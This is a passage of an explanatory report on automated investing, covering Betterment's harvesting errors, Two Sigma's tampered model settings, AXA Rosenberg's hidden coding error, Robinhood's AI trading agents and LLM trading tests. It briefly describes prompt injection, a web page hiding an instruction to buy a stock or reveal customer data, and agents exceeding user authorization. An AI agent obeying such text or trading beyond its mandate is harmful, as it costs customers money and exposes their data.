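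A missed trade doesn't appear on the form, the statement or the trading record. Betterment's emails made this worse, because they went out only after the software had harvested a loss. A client who got no email couldn't tell whether the software had found no losses, hadn't looked that day, or had been off since she joined.

A client would also have trouble judging how much harvesting to expect. Wealthfront publishes the losses it harvested in 2025 for clients with its most common risk score. Clients who joined in 2013 harvested losses worth 0.41% of their portfolios, while those who joined in 2025 harvested 7.91%. The 2013 clients had bought most of their investments at much lower prices, so even the sharp fall in April 2025 left them few losses to take. A client with no harvests for a year could not easily tell whether the software was broken or she had bought when prices were low.

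She could look for a fund in her account that was worth less than she had paid for it. Finding one wouldn't be conclusive, though, because it may make sense for the software to wait. Wealthfront's program compares the tax benefit with the cost of trading and the chance that a larger loss will occur later.

The outside adviser who exposed the database error had an advantage over ordinary clients because he could see several accounts at once. If some harvested losses while similar ones didn't, the market couldn't be the reason. Betterment could have made the same comparison far more easily. It could have listed the accounts that had never harvested a loss despite having the feature on for more than a year, and sorted them by account type. Joint trusts would probably have been near the top.

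A daily log of what the software checked would have worked even better. For each account, it would record whether the client had asked for harvesting, whether the software had scanned the account, what the scan had found, and why the software hadn't traded. The table compares such a log with what clients saw on a day without a harvest.

| Situation | What the log would show | What the client saw |
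|---|---|---|
| Everything working, no losses | Harvesting on, account scanned, no loss found | No trade |
| Scanning every other day | Harvesting on, account not scanned | No trade |
| Two portfolios with overlapping funds | Harvesting on, loss found, sale blocked | No trade |
| Coding error | Client chose on, software set to off | No trade |

Such a log would be small for a company that manages billions of dollars. If all 275,000 accounts that had used Betterment's feature by January 2023 had been open at once, one line per account for each trading day would have come to about 69 million lines a year. The company could summarize the log for clients in a sentence on the monthly statement, such as "We checked your account on 11 of 21 trading days and found no losses to harvest." Clients who had read about daily scans would then have known to ask why their accounts weren't checked on the other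 10 days.

The log has to take each client's choice from a record separate from the program it checks. If the log had used a database that wrongly listed harvesting as "off", the software would have appeared to be correctly leaving those accounts alone. When SEC staff asked which clients had switched on harvesting between March 2016 and October 2017, Betterment couldn't tell them because it hadn't kept accurate records of their choices.

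## Two Sigma: model settings changed by an employee

Two Sigma, a New York firm that managed nearly $60 billion in 2023, uses computer models to trade for hedge funds. In January 2025 it settled SEC charges that it had left known weaknesses in some of those models unfixed for years. During that time an employee allegedly changed the settings of at least fourteen models in secret. Two Sigma itself didn't know how its models were trading, unlike Betterment, which knew it had halved how often it scanned accounts and kept the change from clients.

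### A database that many employees could edit

Two Sigma's researchers build models that forecast the prices of shares and other investments, and the firm trades on the forecasts. Each model has parameters, numbers that the code reads when it runs, so changing a parameter can change what a program does without altering the code. For example, a retail rebalancing program might store the drift that triggers a trade as the number 5. Changing the 5 to 50 would more or less switch off rebalancing, and an engineer who reread the code would find nothing wrong.

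Two Sigma kept the parameters for some of its models in a database that many employees could access without restriction, as ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports. Staff recognized the problem by March 2019, but the firm didn't address it until August 2023, according to the SEC (2025).

The SEC treated the delay as a breach of fiduciary duty. "Doing nothing for years is not the answer," said Sanjay Wadhwa, then acting head of its enforcement division, in a statement that Investment Executive quoted. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money, and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

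### How one setting can inflate a model's record

A firm that already has many models benefits from a new one only if it forecasts something the others miss. Firms therefore often subtract from the new model's forecast whatever the existing models already predict. This is called decorrelation, and a setting controls how much of the overlap the software removes. In its simplest form:

*reported forecast = model's own forecast − setting × existing models' forecast*

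Suppose the existing models forecast that a share will rise by 2%, and a new model forecasts 3%. The firm adds the models' outputs together. With the setting at 1, the new model outputs only the 1% difference, so the total is 3%. With the setting at 0, it outputs the full 3%, and the total is 5% because the firm counts the first 2% twice.

The table assumes a fund buys $10 million of a share for each percentage point of expected gain. The last column assumes the new model's own information is unrelated to the existing forecasts and typically half their size.

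| Setting | New model reports | Combined forecast | Fund buys | Part credited to the new model | Correlation with existing forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | $30 million | $10 million | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | $40 million | $20 million | 0.71 |
| 0 | 3% | 5% | $50 million | $30 million | 0.89 |

If the share price rises by 10%, changing the setting from 1 to 0 raises the profit credited to the new model from $1 million to $3 million, although the model's author has discovered nothing new. If the share price falls by 10%, the change increases the fund's loss from $3 million to $5 million.

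The author's record suffers too when the share falls. But if the existing models are right more often than not, copying them improves his record on average. His bonus also can't fall below zero, so he shares in clients' gains but not their losses.

These numbers are invented, and a real firm would weight its models instead of adding them up. But the SEC's complaint against the employee, Jian Wu, describes the same basic problem. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu told Two Sigma that his models produced unique forecasts, but his changes made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other models. Two Sigma then traded in different amounts and concentrations than it intended.

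Prosecutors allege that Wu made the changes after the firm had approved and released the models, so the firm was trading on settings it had not approved. He had also secretly tested models on data that gave a misleading picture of how they would perform, according to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). If so, catching both problems would have required a second person to rerun the tests as well as check the settings.

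Two Sigma paid Wu $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23 million in 2022. The eightfold increase should probably have prompted a check of whether his models still worked as he had described.

### Who gained and who lost

The changes produced $450 million of gains in some funds and $170 million of losses in others, according to de Paoli in *Two Sigma Faces SEC Scrutiny Over Rogue Researcher, WSJ Says*. The gains came in funds where employees invested alongside outsiders, and clients bore most of the losses. The SEC later estimated the harm to clients at $165 million or more.

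Employees profited from the tampering, but the SEC and prosecutors describe the charges as being about Wu's pay and don't accuse him of steering profits to his colleagues. The employees more likely gained because copying existing forecasts made the funds' bets larger, which would have increased profits where the forecasts were right and losses where they were wrong.

The funds gained $280 million overall, but clients whose funds lost money had no share in the other funds' gains. Clients whose funds gained also had a grievance, though a much smaller one. Their money was exposed to risks that the firm hadn't chosen, and the same bets could have lost money.

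### The case against Wu

Two Sigma told investors in October 2023 that a researcher had "engaged in intentional misconduct", according to Hedgeweek's *Quant Two Sigma suspends employee for misconduct causing client losses*. That December, Wu went to court to force the firm to name the people who had spoken to investors and journalists, so that he could sue them for defamation.

He made two main arguments in his petition, according to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*. He said that researchers regularly changed live models without approval, to fix technical problems or update data, and that no formal policy required them to ask. He also said that the portfolio management and trading group decided which models to use and how much weight to give them, and that he had no part in those decisions.

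The first argument fits what the SEC later found about the firm's controls. It may explain how Wu could make changes, but it doesn't rebut the charge that he lied about them. The second is weaker if the allegations are true, because the trading group would have been choosing weights for models he had misdescribed. Still, the group could have measured how closely his live forecasts matched the others, so the firm may have missed a chance to catch the problem.

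Wu also blamed the weak controls on a feud between Two Sigma's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. The firm disclosed in March 2023 that the dispute was affecting its ability to carry out important research and engineering projects. But staff had raised the weakness four years earlier, and the feud doesn't excuse leaving it unfixed.

The petition ended in 2024, the year Two Sigma fired Wu. On September 11, 2025, prosecutors announced his indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. They allege that when the firm discovered the scheme, he changed the settings again to hide what he had done. They also want to seize his Manhattan apartment, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). The SEC sued him the same day, seeking repayment of his gains, a penalty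 and an order barring him from working with investment advisers.

Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that he had been found or had answered the charges, so no court had tested the allegations.

The case doesn't seem to have driven clients away. Two Sigma managed $85 billion in October 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma executive to exit amid ongoing founders' dispute*.

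### AXA Rosenberg's hidden error

AXA Rosenberg, a unit of the French insurer AXA, managed money for institutions. In January 2007 its programmers accidentally introduced an error into the code that connected its risk model to its optimizer. The error harmed clients, and a senior official concealed it. A letter to clients, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *The $242 Million Software Error*, said that "common-factor risks were significantly underrepresented".

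A common factor is something that moves many shares at once, such as trouble in the banking industry. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 50 bank shares. Each has a volatility of 20% from its own affairs and another 20% from the industry as a whole. The first kind of risk mostly averages out across 50 shares, but the second doesn't:

*volatility = √(20² + 20² ÷ 50) = 20.2%*

If the program leaves out the industry's part, it calculates a volatility of √(20² ÷ 50), or 2.8%. The portfolio then looks extremely safe, so the optimizer keeps buying only banks. A mix-up over units could cause this. If one part of the program sends 20% as 0.20 and the next reads it as 0.20%, the industry's risk almost disappears.

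Staff found the error in June 2009. Barr Rosenberg, who had created the model, told others not to reveal it or fix it immediately, according to InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life*. The firm corrected it between September and mid-November. Rosenberg told SEC examiners about the error in March 2010, after hearing that they were expected. Clients learned of it on April 15, 2010, almost ten months after the discovery.

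The error cost clients $217 million. AXA Rosenberg says that an outside firm, Cornerstone Research, calculated each client's loss. In February 2011, AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay the full amount and pay a $25 million penalty. That September, Barr Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. In November, the company settled a lawsuit by investors for another $65 million, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011).

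| | Two Sigma | AXA Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Settings changed in at least 14 live models | Coding error that hid risk |
| Clients exposed | November 2021 to August 2023 | January 2007 to autumn 2009 |
| Firm knew | Of the weak controls by March 2019 | Of the error in June 2009 |
| Clients told | October 2023 | April 2010 |
| Repaid under or before the SEC settlement | $165 million | $217 million |
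| Firm's penalty | $90 million | $25 million |

The SEC charged AXA Rosenberg with fraud for concealing the error, but the firm's penalty came to 12 cents for each dollar clients lost, compared with 55 cents at Two Sigma. This difference is hard to justify on the facts. Two Sigma's penalty also covered a separate violation of the SEC's whistleblower rule, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

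### Controls on a live model

Someone other than the person who wrote a model has to approve each change to it, and the approver's bonus shouldn't depend on the model's results. The approver also needs to see what the change does. A request to move a setting from 1 to 0 looks harmless, but most people would ask questions if they were told that it raises the correlation with existing models from 0 to 0.89.

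Reviewing model changes delays them. Wu had a point that models need frequent small repairs, and a firm that sent every repair to a committee would trade on stale data. The firm could let routine data updates through automatically and let a researcher shut down a faulty model without approval, but require a second person to approve anything that changes a model's forecasts.

A firm also needs a history of its settings. If a database keeps only the current values, anyone who can edit it can change a setting and later change it back without leaving a trace. Versioning prevents this by recording each change as a new entry with the date, the old and new values, and the names of the author and approver. No employee who can edit the settings should be able to edit the history. The history also helps after an honest mistake, because the firm needs the earlier settings to work out what the software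 would otherwise have bought and how much clients lost.

An alarm can then compare the settings in use with the last approved version each day before trading starts. If the allegations are right, the scheme ran for 21 months, and this check could have caught Wu's first change within a day. The check costs little and doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

The same alarm would not have caught the error at AXA Rosenberg, where the faulty code was presumably the approved version. To catch that kind of error, a firm has to compare the model's behavior with its forecasts. In the bank example, the program predicts a volatility of 2.8% and the fund's real volatility is about 20%, a gap the firm would soon notice. AXA Rosenberg's discrepancy was probably smaller, and it was harder to notice because it arose during the financial crisis, when almost every risk forecast was too low. Checks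 on behavior also matter when software depends on an outside company's language model, which can change without anyone at the firm changing a setting.

Even the best controls miss some errors, and firms need to report them. AXA Rosenberg's clients were institutions with far more expertise than someone investing $10,000 through an app, but they still needed the firm to tell them about its error. Because it didn't, they couldn't withdraw or demand a faster fix while the optimizer was still miscalculating their risk.

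Clients don't want a notice about every bug, so a sensible threshold for telling them is whether the error changed what they held or earned. The person who applies that test shouldn't be the one who built the model, as Rosenberg was, because the builder has the most to lose from the answer.

If management stays quiet about a problem, clients' last protection is employees who report it. At both firms, some employees knew long before clients did. Two Sigma broke the whistleblower rule, which forbids firms from hindering people who want to report possible violations to the SEC.

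## Robinhood's accounts for AI agents

Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg repaid clients for losses caused by faults in models the firms ran. Robinhood, a large American online brokerage, now lets customers have an AI agent trade for them, under terms that make the customers bear such losses. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) connected to tools that let it take actions such as placing orders or making payments.

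### From connected agents to built-in ones

On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) opened a beta test that let customers connect AI agents they already used, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to an agentic account. This is a separately funded brokerage account in which the agent may trade. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links language models to outside services.

Robinhood decides which actions the agent can request. An early list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* names ten tools. Seven look up information such as share prices and the customer's holdings. Of the other three, one simulates an order and returns warnings, one places an order, and one cancels an order. If the customer types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", the agent might look up the price, simulate the order and then place it. Robinhood's server carries out each request.

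None of the ten tools can withdraw money or send it to anyone, so a fraudster who misled the agent couldn't have it wire him the customer's cash. He could make it buy a bad stock, but he would have to profit from that indirectly, perhaps by selling his own shares to the customer.

The beta covered only shares, but agents can now also trade options (contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price) and cryptocurrency, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the companies it lists. Agents can't combine several options in one order, and they can't transfer or lend crypto.

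Setting up the first version required an outside AI service and a desktop computer. On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its phone app. The customer names her agent, opens an agentic account and picks a model. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. He reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. Robinhood said only that the agents would be available "soon" to eligible US customers.

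By October 27, chief executive Vlad Tenev had told investors that customers could now use agents inside the app, though the feature was at an early stage. His remarks appear in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the firm's earnings call.

### How much customers use them

Over 150,000 customers, about half a percent of the total, had opened agentic accounts by late September. Finder reports about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trades, presumably as of later in the autumn. Tenev said in October that the accounts held over $250 million.

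If those figures date from about the same time, the average account holds around $1,250. Some accounts are probably empty, so the funded ones would hold more on average. Wealthfront's investment accounts hold more than 200 times as much money in total.

Customers' agents have traded $1.6 billion in about five months in accounts that hold $250 million, more than six times the balance. The true turnover rate is probably higher, because the accounts started from zero and held less for most of that time. But the $1.6 billion is "notional", which for options usually means the value of the underlying shares rather than the smaller sum the customer paid, so it may overstate the turnover. For comparison, the software that sold $720 of bonds and bought $720 of stocks after a 30% crash traded less than a fifth of the client's account. Most people with agentic accounts seem to want something more active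 than a rebalanced portfolio.

Robinhood also reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, which is about 200 times per account. Most of these uses must be agents looking things up, although Roberts described them as transactions. Even if customers had done all $1.6 billion of their trading in a single month, 30 million trades a day that month would average less than $3 each. The lookups fit Mazzilli's *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood*, which describes customers using agents for research as well as trading.

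No large loss or disputed trade by an agent seems to have become public by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the agents make few mistakes, because a $1,250 loss is unlikely to make the news. Robinhood's announcements also include figures for accounts, dollars and tool uses, but not for mistaken orders, complaints or customers' gains and losses.

### A separate account that the agent can't trade outside

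If a customer has $10,000 in her main Robinhood account and puts another $1,000 into an agentic account, the agent can trade only with the $1,000. This limit is the best of Robinhood's safeguards because it holds even if the model's interpretation of her request is completely wrong. Clients of automated portfolio managers often lack this protection, since the software manages everything they have deposited.

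The separate account limits how much a customer can lose but doesn't make the investments safe. A portfolio with 60% in stocks lost about 20% in the 2020 crash, while an agent that puts $1,000 into one option can lose all of it in a week. Robinhood warns customers that they could lose their entire investment. The limit rises whenever the customer adds money, which she is most likely to do after a run of good luck.

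Within the account, the customer's instructions are the mandate. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives examples with made-up ticker symbols. One is to rebalance to 20% in one stock and 80% in another, which leaves little to interpret. Another is to spend $100 on ROAR "every time the price decreases 2% or more" in a day.

That instruction looks just as precise, but it can be read in at least two ways. If ROAR falls 12% in a day, the agent could buy once, because the stock has had one bad day. It could also buy at every 2% drop, for a total of six purchases and $600. The customer may not realize her instruction is ambiguous until the stock falls. Engineers building an automated portfolio manager have to settle such a question before the code can run, and the answer is then the same for every client. A language model may interpret the same instruction differently from one day to the next.

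### What an outside agent can read

An outside agent can trade in one of a customer's Robinhood accounts but read all of them. According to Robinhood's overview, the agent can see the customer's account numbers, positions, balances, transaction history, and watchlists.

A good reason to let an agent see a customer's main account is that it can take account of savings held elsewhere, which robo-advisers rarely do. If the agent sees $10,000 of technology shares there, it can warn her against buying more in the agentic account.

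The customer's data goes to the company that runs the model, under that company's terms rather than Robinhood's. Disconnecting the agent later presumably stops it from reading anything new, but doesn't retrieve what it has already read. The separate account doesn't protect against this, because the harm would come from what the agent reads, not from its trades. An agent that reads news sites and social media can also encounter text written to manipulate it, which is called prompt injection. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to buy a certain stock or reveal information about the customer.

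Robinhood could have let outside agents see less account information. On the same day in May, it launched a virtual credit card for agents, and by default an agent with that card can't see any other Robinhood account information. A setting that let customers choose which accounts their trading agents could read would keep most of the benefit for those who want it.

### Trade-size limits, approval and alerts

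Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time, according to Roberts. This guards against a single large mistake, such as an order for $1,000 when the customer meant $100, but does much less against many small ones. With a $100 limit, ten orders could still invest all of a $1,000 account.

Frequent trading can also drain an account without any single bad trade. Suppose the agent buys and sells $100 of a stock 20 times a day, and the stock's bid-ask spread is 0.5%. Each round trip costs 50 cents, so the customer loses $10 a day, or about $210 over a month of 21 trading days, even if the stock's price never changes. A limit on the number of trades, or on the total loss before the agent must stop, would cap these losses.

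Requiring approval would also catch it, if the customer reads what she approves. By default, she must confirm each trade the built-in agents propose, but she can turn this setting off at any time. French savers who had to approve each rebalancing proposal acted on fewer than half of them, but a customer who ignores a trading agent's proposal usually loses only a chance to trade.

Outside agents have had weaker protection. At launch, Robinhood wrote that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate". Its overview warns that an agent can place trades without confirmation if the customer has asked it to. This suggests that the check depended on the agent following its instructions, and a model that misreads a trading instruction could also misread an instruction to ask first. A check on Robinhood's server would instead hold an order until the customer tapped a button. Finder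 reports that Robinhood is now adding approvals for outside agents but that some customers don't have them yet.

Every trade triggers a push notification, and the app shows a live feed of what the agent has done. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the feed covers outside agents as well as built-in ones. Betterment's clients got less information in June 2016, when the firm held back their orders. But Robinhood's notifications come after the trade, and a customer who is asleep won't see them until later.

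That will matter more when Robinhood introduces Loops, which will have the agent repeat an instruction around the clock. Robinhood's example is an overnight strategy "to look for opportunities while you sleep". Robinhood described Loops as coming soon in late September, and still did on its product page after the launch. Customers can already trade hundreds of stocks and ETFs at any hour from Sunday evening to Friday evening, and Robinhood plans to add weekends. Fewer people trade at night, so spreads tend to be wider. Betterment refused to trade in the first half hour of the day for a similar reason.

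Approval and Loops also conflict. If the agent finds an opportunity at 3 a.m. and needs approval, the order waits until the customer wakes up, when the price may have changed. Anyone who wants the overnight strategy to work has a strong reason to turn approval off. Robinhood didn't explain in its announcement how the two features would work together. One compromise would be to let the customer approve limits in the evening, such as two purchases of up to $50 each, and have the server reject anything beyond them.

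### Pausing the agent

A customer can disconnect her agent with one tap. That should stop new orders, but it presumably leaves her holding whatever the agent has bought. If the agent has put $1,000 into a falling stock, she would still have to decide whether to sell.

A customer also needs a working app to stop her agent through Robinhood. In February 2018, Betterment's software apparently kept trading while clients couldn't log in. A customer with an outside agent can instead shut it down at the AI service she uses. A built-in agent runs in the same app she would use to pause it, so an outage could leave her unable to stop it while it kept trading. Robinhood acknowledges in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

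### Who answers for a bad trade

A robo-adviser takes on a fiduciary duty when it accepts discretionary authority over a client's account. Robinhood treats the agentic account as self-directed, the legal category for an ordinary account in which the customer picks the shares. It tells customers in its overview that "all investment decisions are yours" when an agent places orders, and that they assume all the risk of the agent's trades.

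| | Robo-adviser | Customer's own agent | Robinhood's built-in agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chooses the trades | The firm's software | A model from an outside company | A model from Robinhood's menu |
| Who sets the mandate | Mostly the firm, using a questionnaire | The customer, in her own words | The customer, in her own words |
| Duty the firm accepts for those choices | Fiduciary duty | None | None |
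| Approval of each trade | Usually none | Reaching customers gradually | On unless she turns it off |
| Who bears the loss if the software errs | The firm, if it broke its duty | The customer | The customer |

Robinhood also runs a service of the first kind, Robinhood Strategies, which manages portfolios through a subsidiary that is a registered investment adviser and publishes a brochure of its fees and conflicts of interest. Robinhood's customers can therefore have software trade for them under either of two very different sets of duties.

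Robinhood has a fairly strong case that it shouldn't have to answer for the decisions of outside agents. The customer chooses the model, writes the instructions, decides how much to risk and can stop at any time. The broker sees requests to look up a price or place an order, but it has no practical way to judge the reasoning of another company's model. A broker that had to answer for every agent would probably refuse to connect any, and determined customers would then go back to the earlier workarounds and unofficial connections, which had no separate account or activity feed. Robinhood also plainly warns customers that agents can misinterpret instructions, use outdated information and behave in unexpected ways.

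Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" but also warns that the agent may behave unexpectedly. These statements are hard to reconcile when the agent goes beyond its instructions. If a customer asked for one $100 purchase and the agent made six, it is a stretch to call the last five her decisions, though she did decide to take the risk of using an agent. The law could reasonably hold her responsible for that risk when the agent picks a stock that falls, but less reasonably when it does something she never asked for.

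Robinhood offers some help with the second kind of case. In May it promised that its support staff could review what a customer had asked an agent to do, compare it with what the agent did, and help resolve disputes. That would be valuable, but it isn't a promise to pay her back. It also fits awkwardly with the same announcement's disclaimer that Robinhood "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. A customer's conversation with an outside agent takes place on another company's system, so Robinhood may see only the resulting orders.

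The argument is much harder to accept for the built-in agents. Robinhood picks the models on the menu, supplies the market data, hosts the agent in its own app and makes one model, GPT-6 Luna, free until the end of the year. Yet its product page carries the same disclaimer and refers to "third-party" agents. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and that following one is like acting on something the customer heard from a friend or found on the internet. But unlike a friend, a built-in agent also places the trades in the customer's account, and it runs on a model Robinhood selected.

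Robinhood's marketing makes the comparison with a friend even harder to sustain. In its September announcement, the company promised that anyone could build an agent "regardless of their familiarity with AI", but its disclosures make customers responsible for monitoring positions and checking that the agent works as intended. Wealthfront similarly described its Risk Parity Fund as suitable only for investors who understood derivatives, yet added it to ordinary clients' accounts by default. Robinhood at least requires customers to opt in by opening the account and moving money into it.

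### What the agents earn for Robinhood

Robinhood charges no commission on shares but earns revenue when customers trade, so it earns more from an agent that trades often than from one that buys an index fund and holds it. Its trading revenue reached a record in the quarter to September 2026. This conflict of interest is of the same general kind as Schwab's over how much of its clients' portfolios to keep in cash, and a registered adviser would have to disclose it in a brochure. Nothing public suggests that Robinhood steers its agents toward frequent trading. Mazzilli reports that the size of Robinhood's opportunity depends on how much of an edge agents give investors.

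Customers can also subscribe to data from outside companies through Agent Apps. Most cost $10 a month, or $120 a year, which is almost 10% of a $1,250 account. The most expensive, a tool for options traders, costs $30 a month, or 29% of the same account each year. Wealthfront would charge about $3 a year on that amount. Customers also pay for the model once any free period ends. Robinhood's executives told Roberts that this would be negligible for most transactions, but an agent that makes 200 requests a day could cost noticeably more. Few investors can expect to beat the market by enough to cover a 10% annual cost, so the apps make sense only for people with much larger accounts.

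### The letter to the SEC

The clearest statement of the critics' case is a letter from a group of House Democrats to SEC chair Paul Atkins, published on June 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The Democrats accepted that agents might help people invest better, but their main complaint was that brokers' disclaimers left it unclear who was responsible, even though customers trading through a registered broker reasonably expect certain protections. They also pointed out that the AI companies have operated largely outside securities regulation, although their systems now make or enable investment decisions for the public.

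In their letter, the lawmakers asked the SEC 13 questions and requested answers by July 31. Several were about whether a broker keeps its usual obligations when a customer uses an outside agent, and whether the AI developer might have to register as a broker or adviser. Others were about whether the SEC had approved the launch in any way, and whether it had required safeguards such as trade approval, transaction logs and limits on order size. The lawmakers also raised the possibility that agents would act on false information or hidden instructions.

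One of their concerns was herding, in which many agents trained on similar data make the same trade at once. The accounts hold $250 million in total, which is too little to move the whole market but could move the share prices of small companies. One of Robinhood's suggested prompts is for a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". If 1% of the money in agentic accounts, or $2.5 million, went into the same little-known company, it could push up the price of a stock that normally trades $1 million a day. Offering one model for free makes it more likely that many agents will reason alike.

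The signatories included the senior Democrats on three House subcommittees, but as members of the minority party they couldn't force the SEC to reply. By August 13, two weeks after the deadline, a blogger at elmerdata.ai could find no public answer (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026). In late September, Roberts still thought it was unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong.

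### What current rules cover

The lawmakers urged the SEC to return to a rule it had proposed in July 2023 and withdrawn in June 2025. The rule would have applied when brokers and advisers used predictive technology in dealing with investors. A firm would have had to find any conflict of interest that put its own interests ahead of the investor's and remove it or neutralize its effect, rather than just disclose it.

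Financial firms fairly objected that the rule defined the technology so broadly that it could cover a spreadsheet. Still, the rule would have been useful for checking whether anything in the design of the built-in agents favors frequent trading. It would have fitted outside agents poorly, because the customer rather than the broker uses the technology.

Without that rule, much depends on whether an agent's suggestion counts as a recommendation by the broker. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must act in her best interest, but the regulation doesn't apply if she picks the investment without a recommendation. Regulators consider how closely a suggestion is tailored to the customer and whether it amounts to a call to act. A built-in agent that reviews her holdings and proposes a particular stock seems to meet both tests.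 The remaining dispute is whether the recommendation comes from Robinhood, from the company that made the model, or from nobody the regulation covers.

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a speech from spring 2026, Atkins said that firms remain "responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must inform investors how they use them. Both sides could use this principle, because it is hard to argue that Robinhood deployed an agent that a customer brought from elsewhere, or that it didn't deploy one it put in its own app.

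Atkins also made clear that he didn't want a new body of rules for AI. He promised that the SEC wouldn't dictate which models firms use, and he cited its approach to electronic trading systems in the 1990s as an example to follow. The agency had let those systems develop for several years before writing rules for them. He acknowledged that errors could spread quickly if many firms adopted the same tools, but the specific rules he proposed in the speech were for blockchain-based markets, not AI agents. He was speaking for himself, not the whole commission.

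Waiting to write rules has an advantage, since rules written in May 2026 would have missed the built-in agents that arrived four months later. But customers are signing up in the meantime without knowing what protection they have. The SEC could clear up the most important point without a new rule by stating whether a broker's built-in agent makes recommendations on the broker's behalf.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has written more about agents, though mostly as advice. *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, reminds brokers that existing rules apply whatever technology they use, including the requirement to supervise their business. It also lists risks that fit the agentic account well. Agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user authorized, or reason in so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a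 result.

FINRA suggests that firms consider where to require human oversight, how to track an agent's actions, and how to restrict what it can do. For AI tools in general, it suggests logging prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model was in use. In a dispute over the ROAR instruction, these records would show whether the model's maker had updated the model between Tuesday and Thursday while the customer's words stayed the same.

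*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, the FINRA executive who helps lead its work on AI, lists trade-execution agents among the types that brokers are beginning to explore. Ruppert says the post creates no new requirements. The larger difficulty is that FINRA addresses brokers about the agents that brokers use. That doesn't include a customer's own agent, and Robinhood's disclaimers imply that it doesn't include the built-in agents either. If FINRA counted the built-in agents as ones Robinhood uses, Robinhood's statement that it doesn't supervise them would conflict directly with FINRA's supervision rule.

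Until regulators settle these points, a customer who loses money to an agent's error is in a weaker position than Betterment's clients were. The SEC could penalize Betterment for breaching its fiduciary duty and pay the money to clients. Robinhood still has a broker's duties, such as seeking good prices for orders and advertising honestly. Those duties would help a customer if Robinhood mishandled her order or misled her about the product, but probably not if the agent placed an order she didn't want.

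### Other brokers

Other firms also opened accounts to agents. Roberts lists eToro, Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase as letting customers connect their own agents through MCP, though none had offered built-in trading agents to a customer base as large as Robinhood's. Finder, however, describes Public as keeping its AI inside its own app, so Public may offer both or may have changed its approach.

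Webull, another brokerage, also lets customers bring their own agents. According to Finder, those agents can trade futures and contracts on the outcome of events, which Robinhood doesn't yet let agents trade. Choosing limits matters more with these products, because a futures trader can lose more than she put down.

SoFi's design is more cautious. Its Composer tool carries out strategies with fixed rules that customers have reviewed in advance. They can't tell an agent in plain English what they want, but they can find out before the first trade whether "every time the price decreases 2%" means one purchase or six.

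## Tests of AI agents that manage money

Robinhood doesn't publish how well its customers' agents trade, so the best evidence comes from tests in which researchers gave language models real or simulated money. The five tests below ran between late 2025 and December 2026. Newer versions have since replaced most of the models tested.

### Five tests and their results

The best-known test is Alpha Arena, a contest that the research lab Nof1 runs with real money. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency using the same prompts, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

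Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six small and mid-size models on replays of the US stock market during the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026. Every fifth trading day, the agent received prices and recent headlines and could buy or sell. Most runs hid company names and dates because the models' training data covered 2020 and 2022.

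In *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), 13 models could trade ten Chinese technology stocks three times a day. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of agents that their lab ran for customers. The first, DX Terminal Pro, traded memecoins (cryptocurrencies that start as jokes) with customers' own money. The second, DXAP, traded crypto futures, mostly in practice accounts.

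In the most recent test, the AI testing company Andon Labs had three current models start online businesses on November 30, 2026, each with its own bank account and debit card. The test isn't about investing.

| Test | Money | What agents could do | Length | Result | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | $10,000 per model, real | Trade crypto, including bets on falling prices | Just over 2 weeks | 4 of 6 models lost money | Cash: 0% |
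| Wang, 2026 period | $100,000 per run, simulated | Hold up to 10 of 56 large US stocks, without borrowing | 217 trading days | −0.6% to 8.1%, by model | S&P 500 fund: 12.1% |
| AStockArena | 1 million yuan per model, simulated | Trade ten stocks, with at most 50% in one | 82 trading days | −3.6% to 10.8% | Buy and hold: 1.7% |
| DX Terminal Pro | About 1.4 ether per customer, real | Trade 12 memecoins | 21 days | The median account lost about half | Keeping the ether: 0% |
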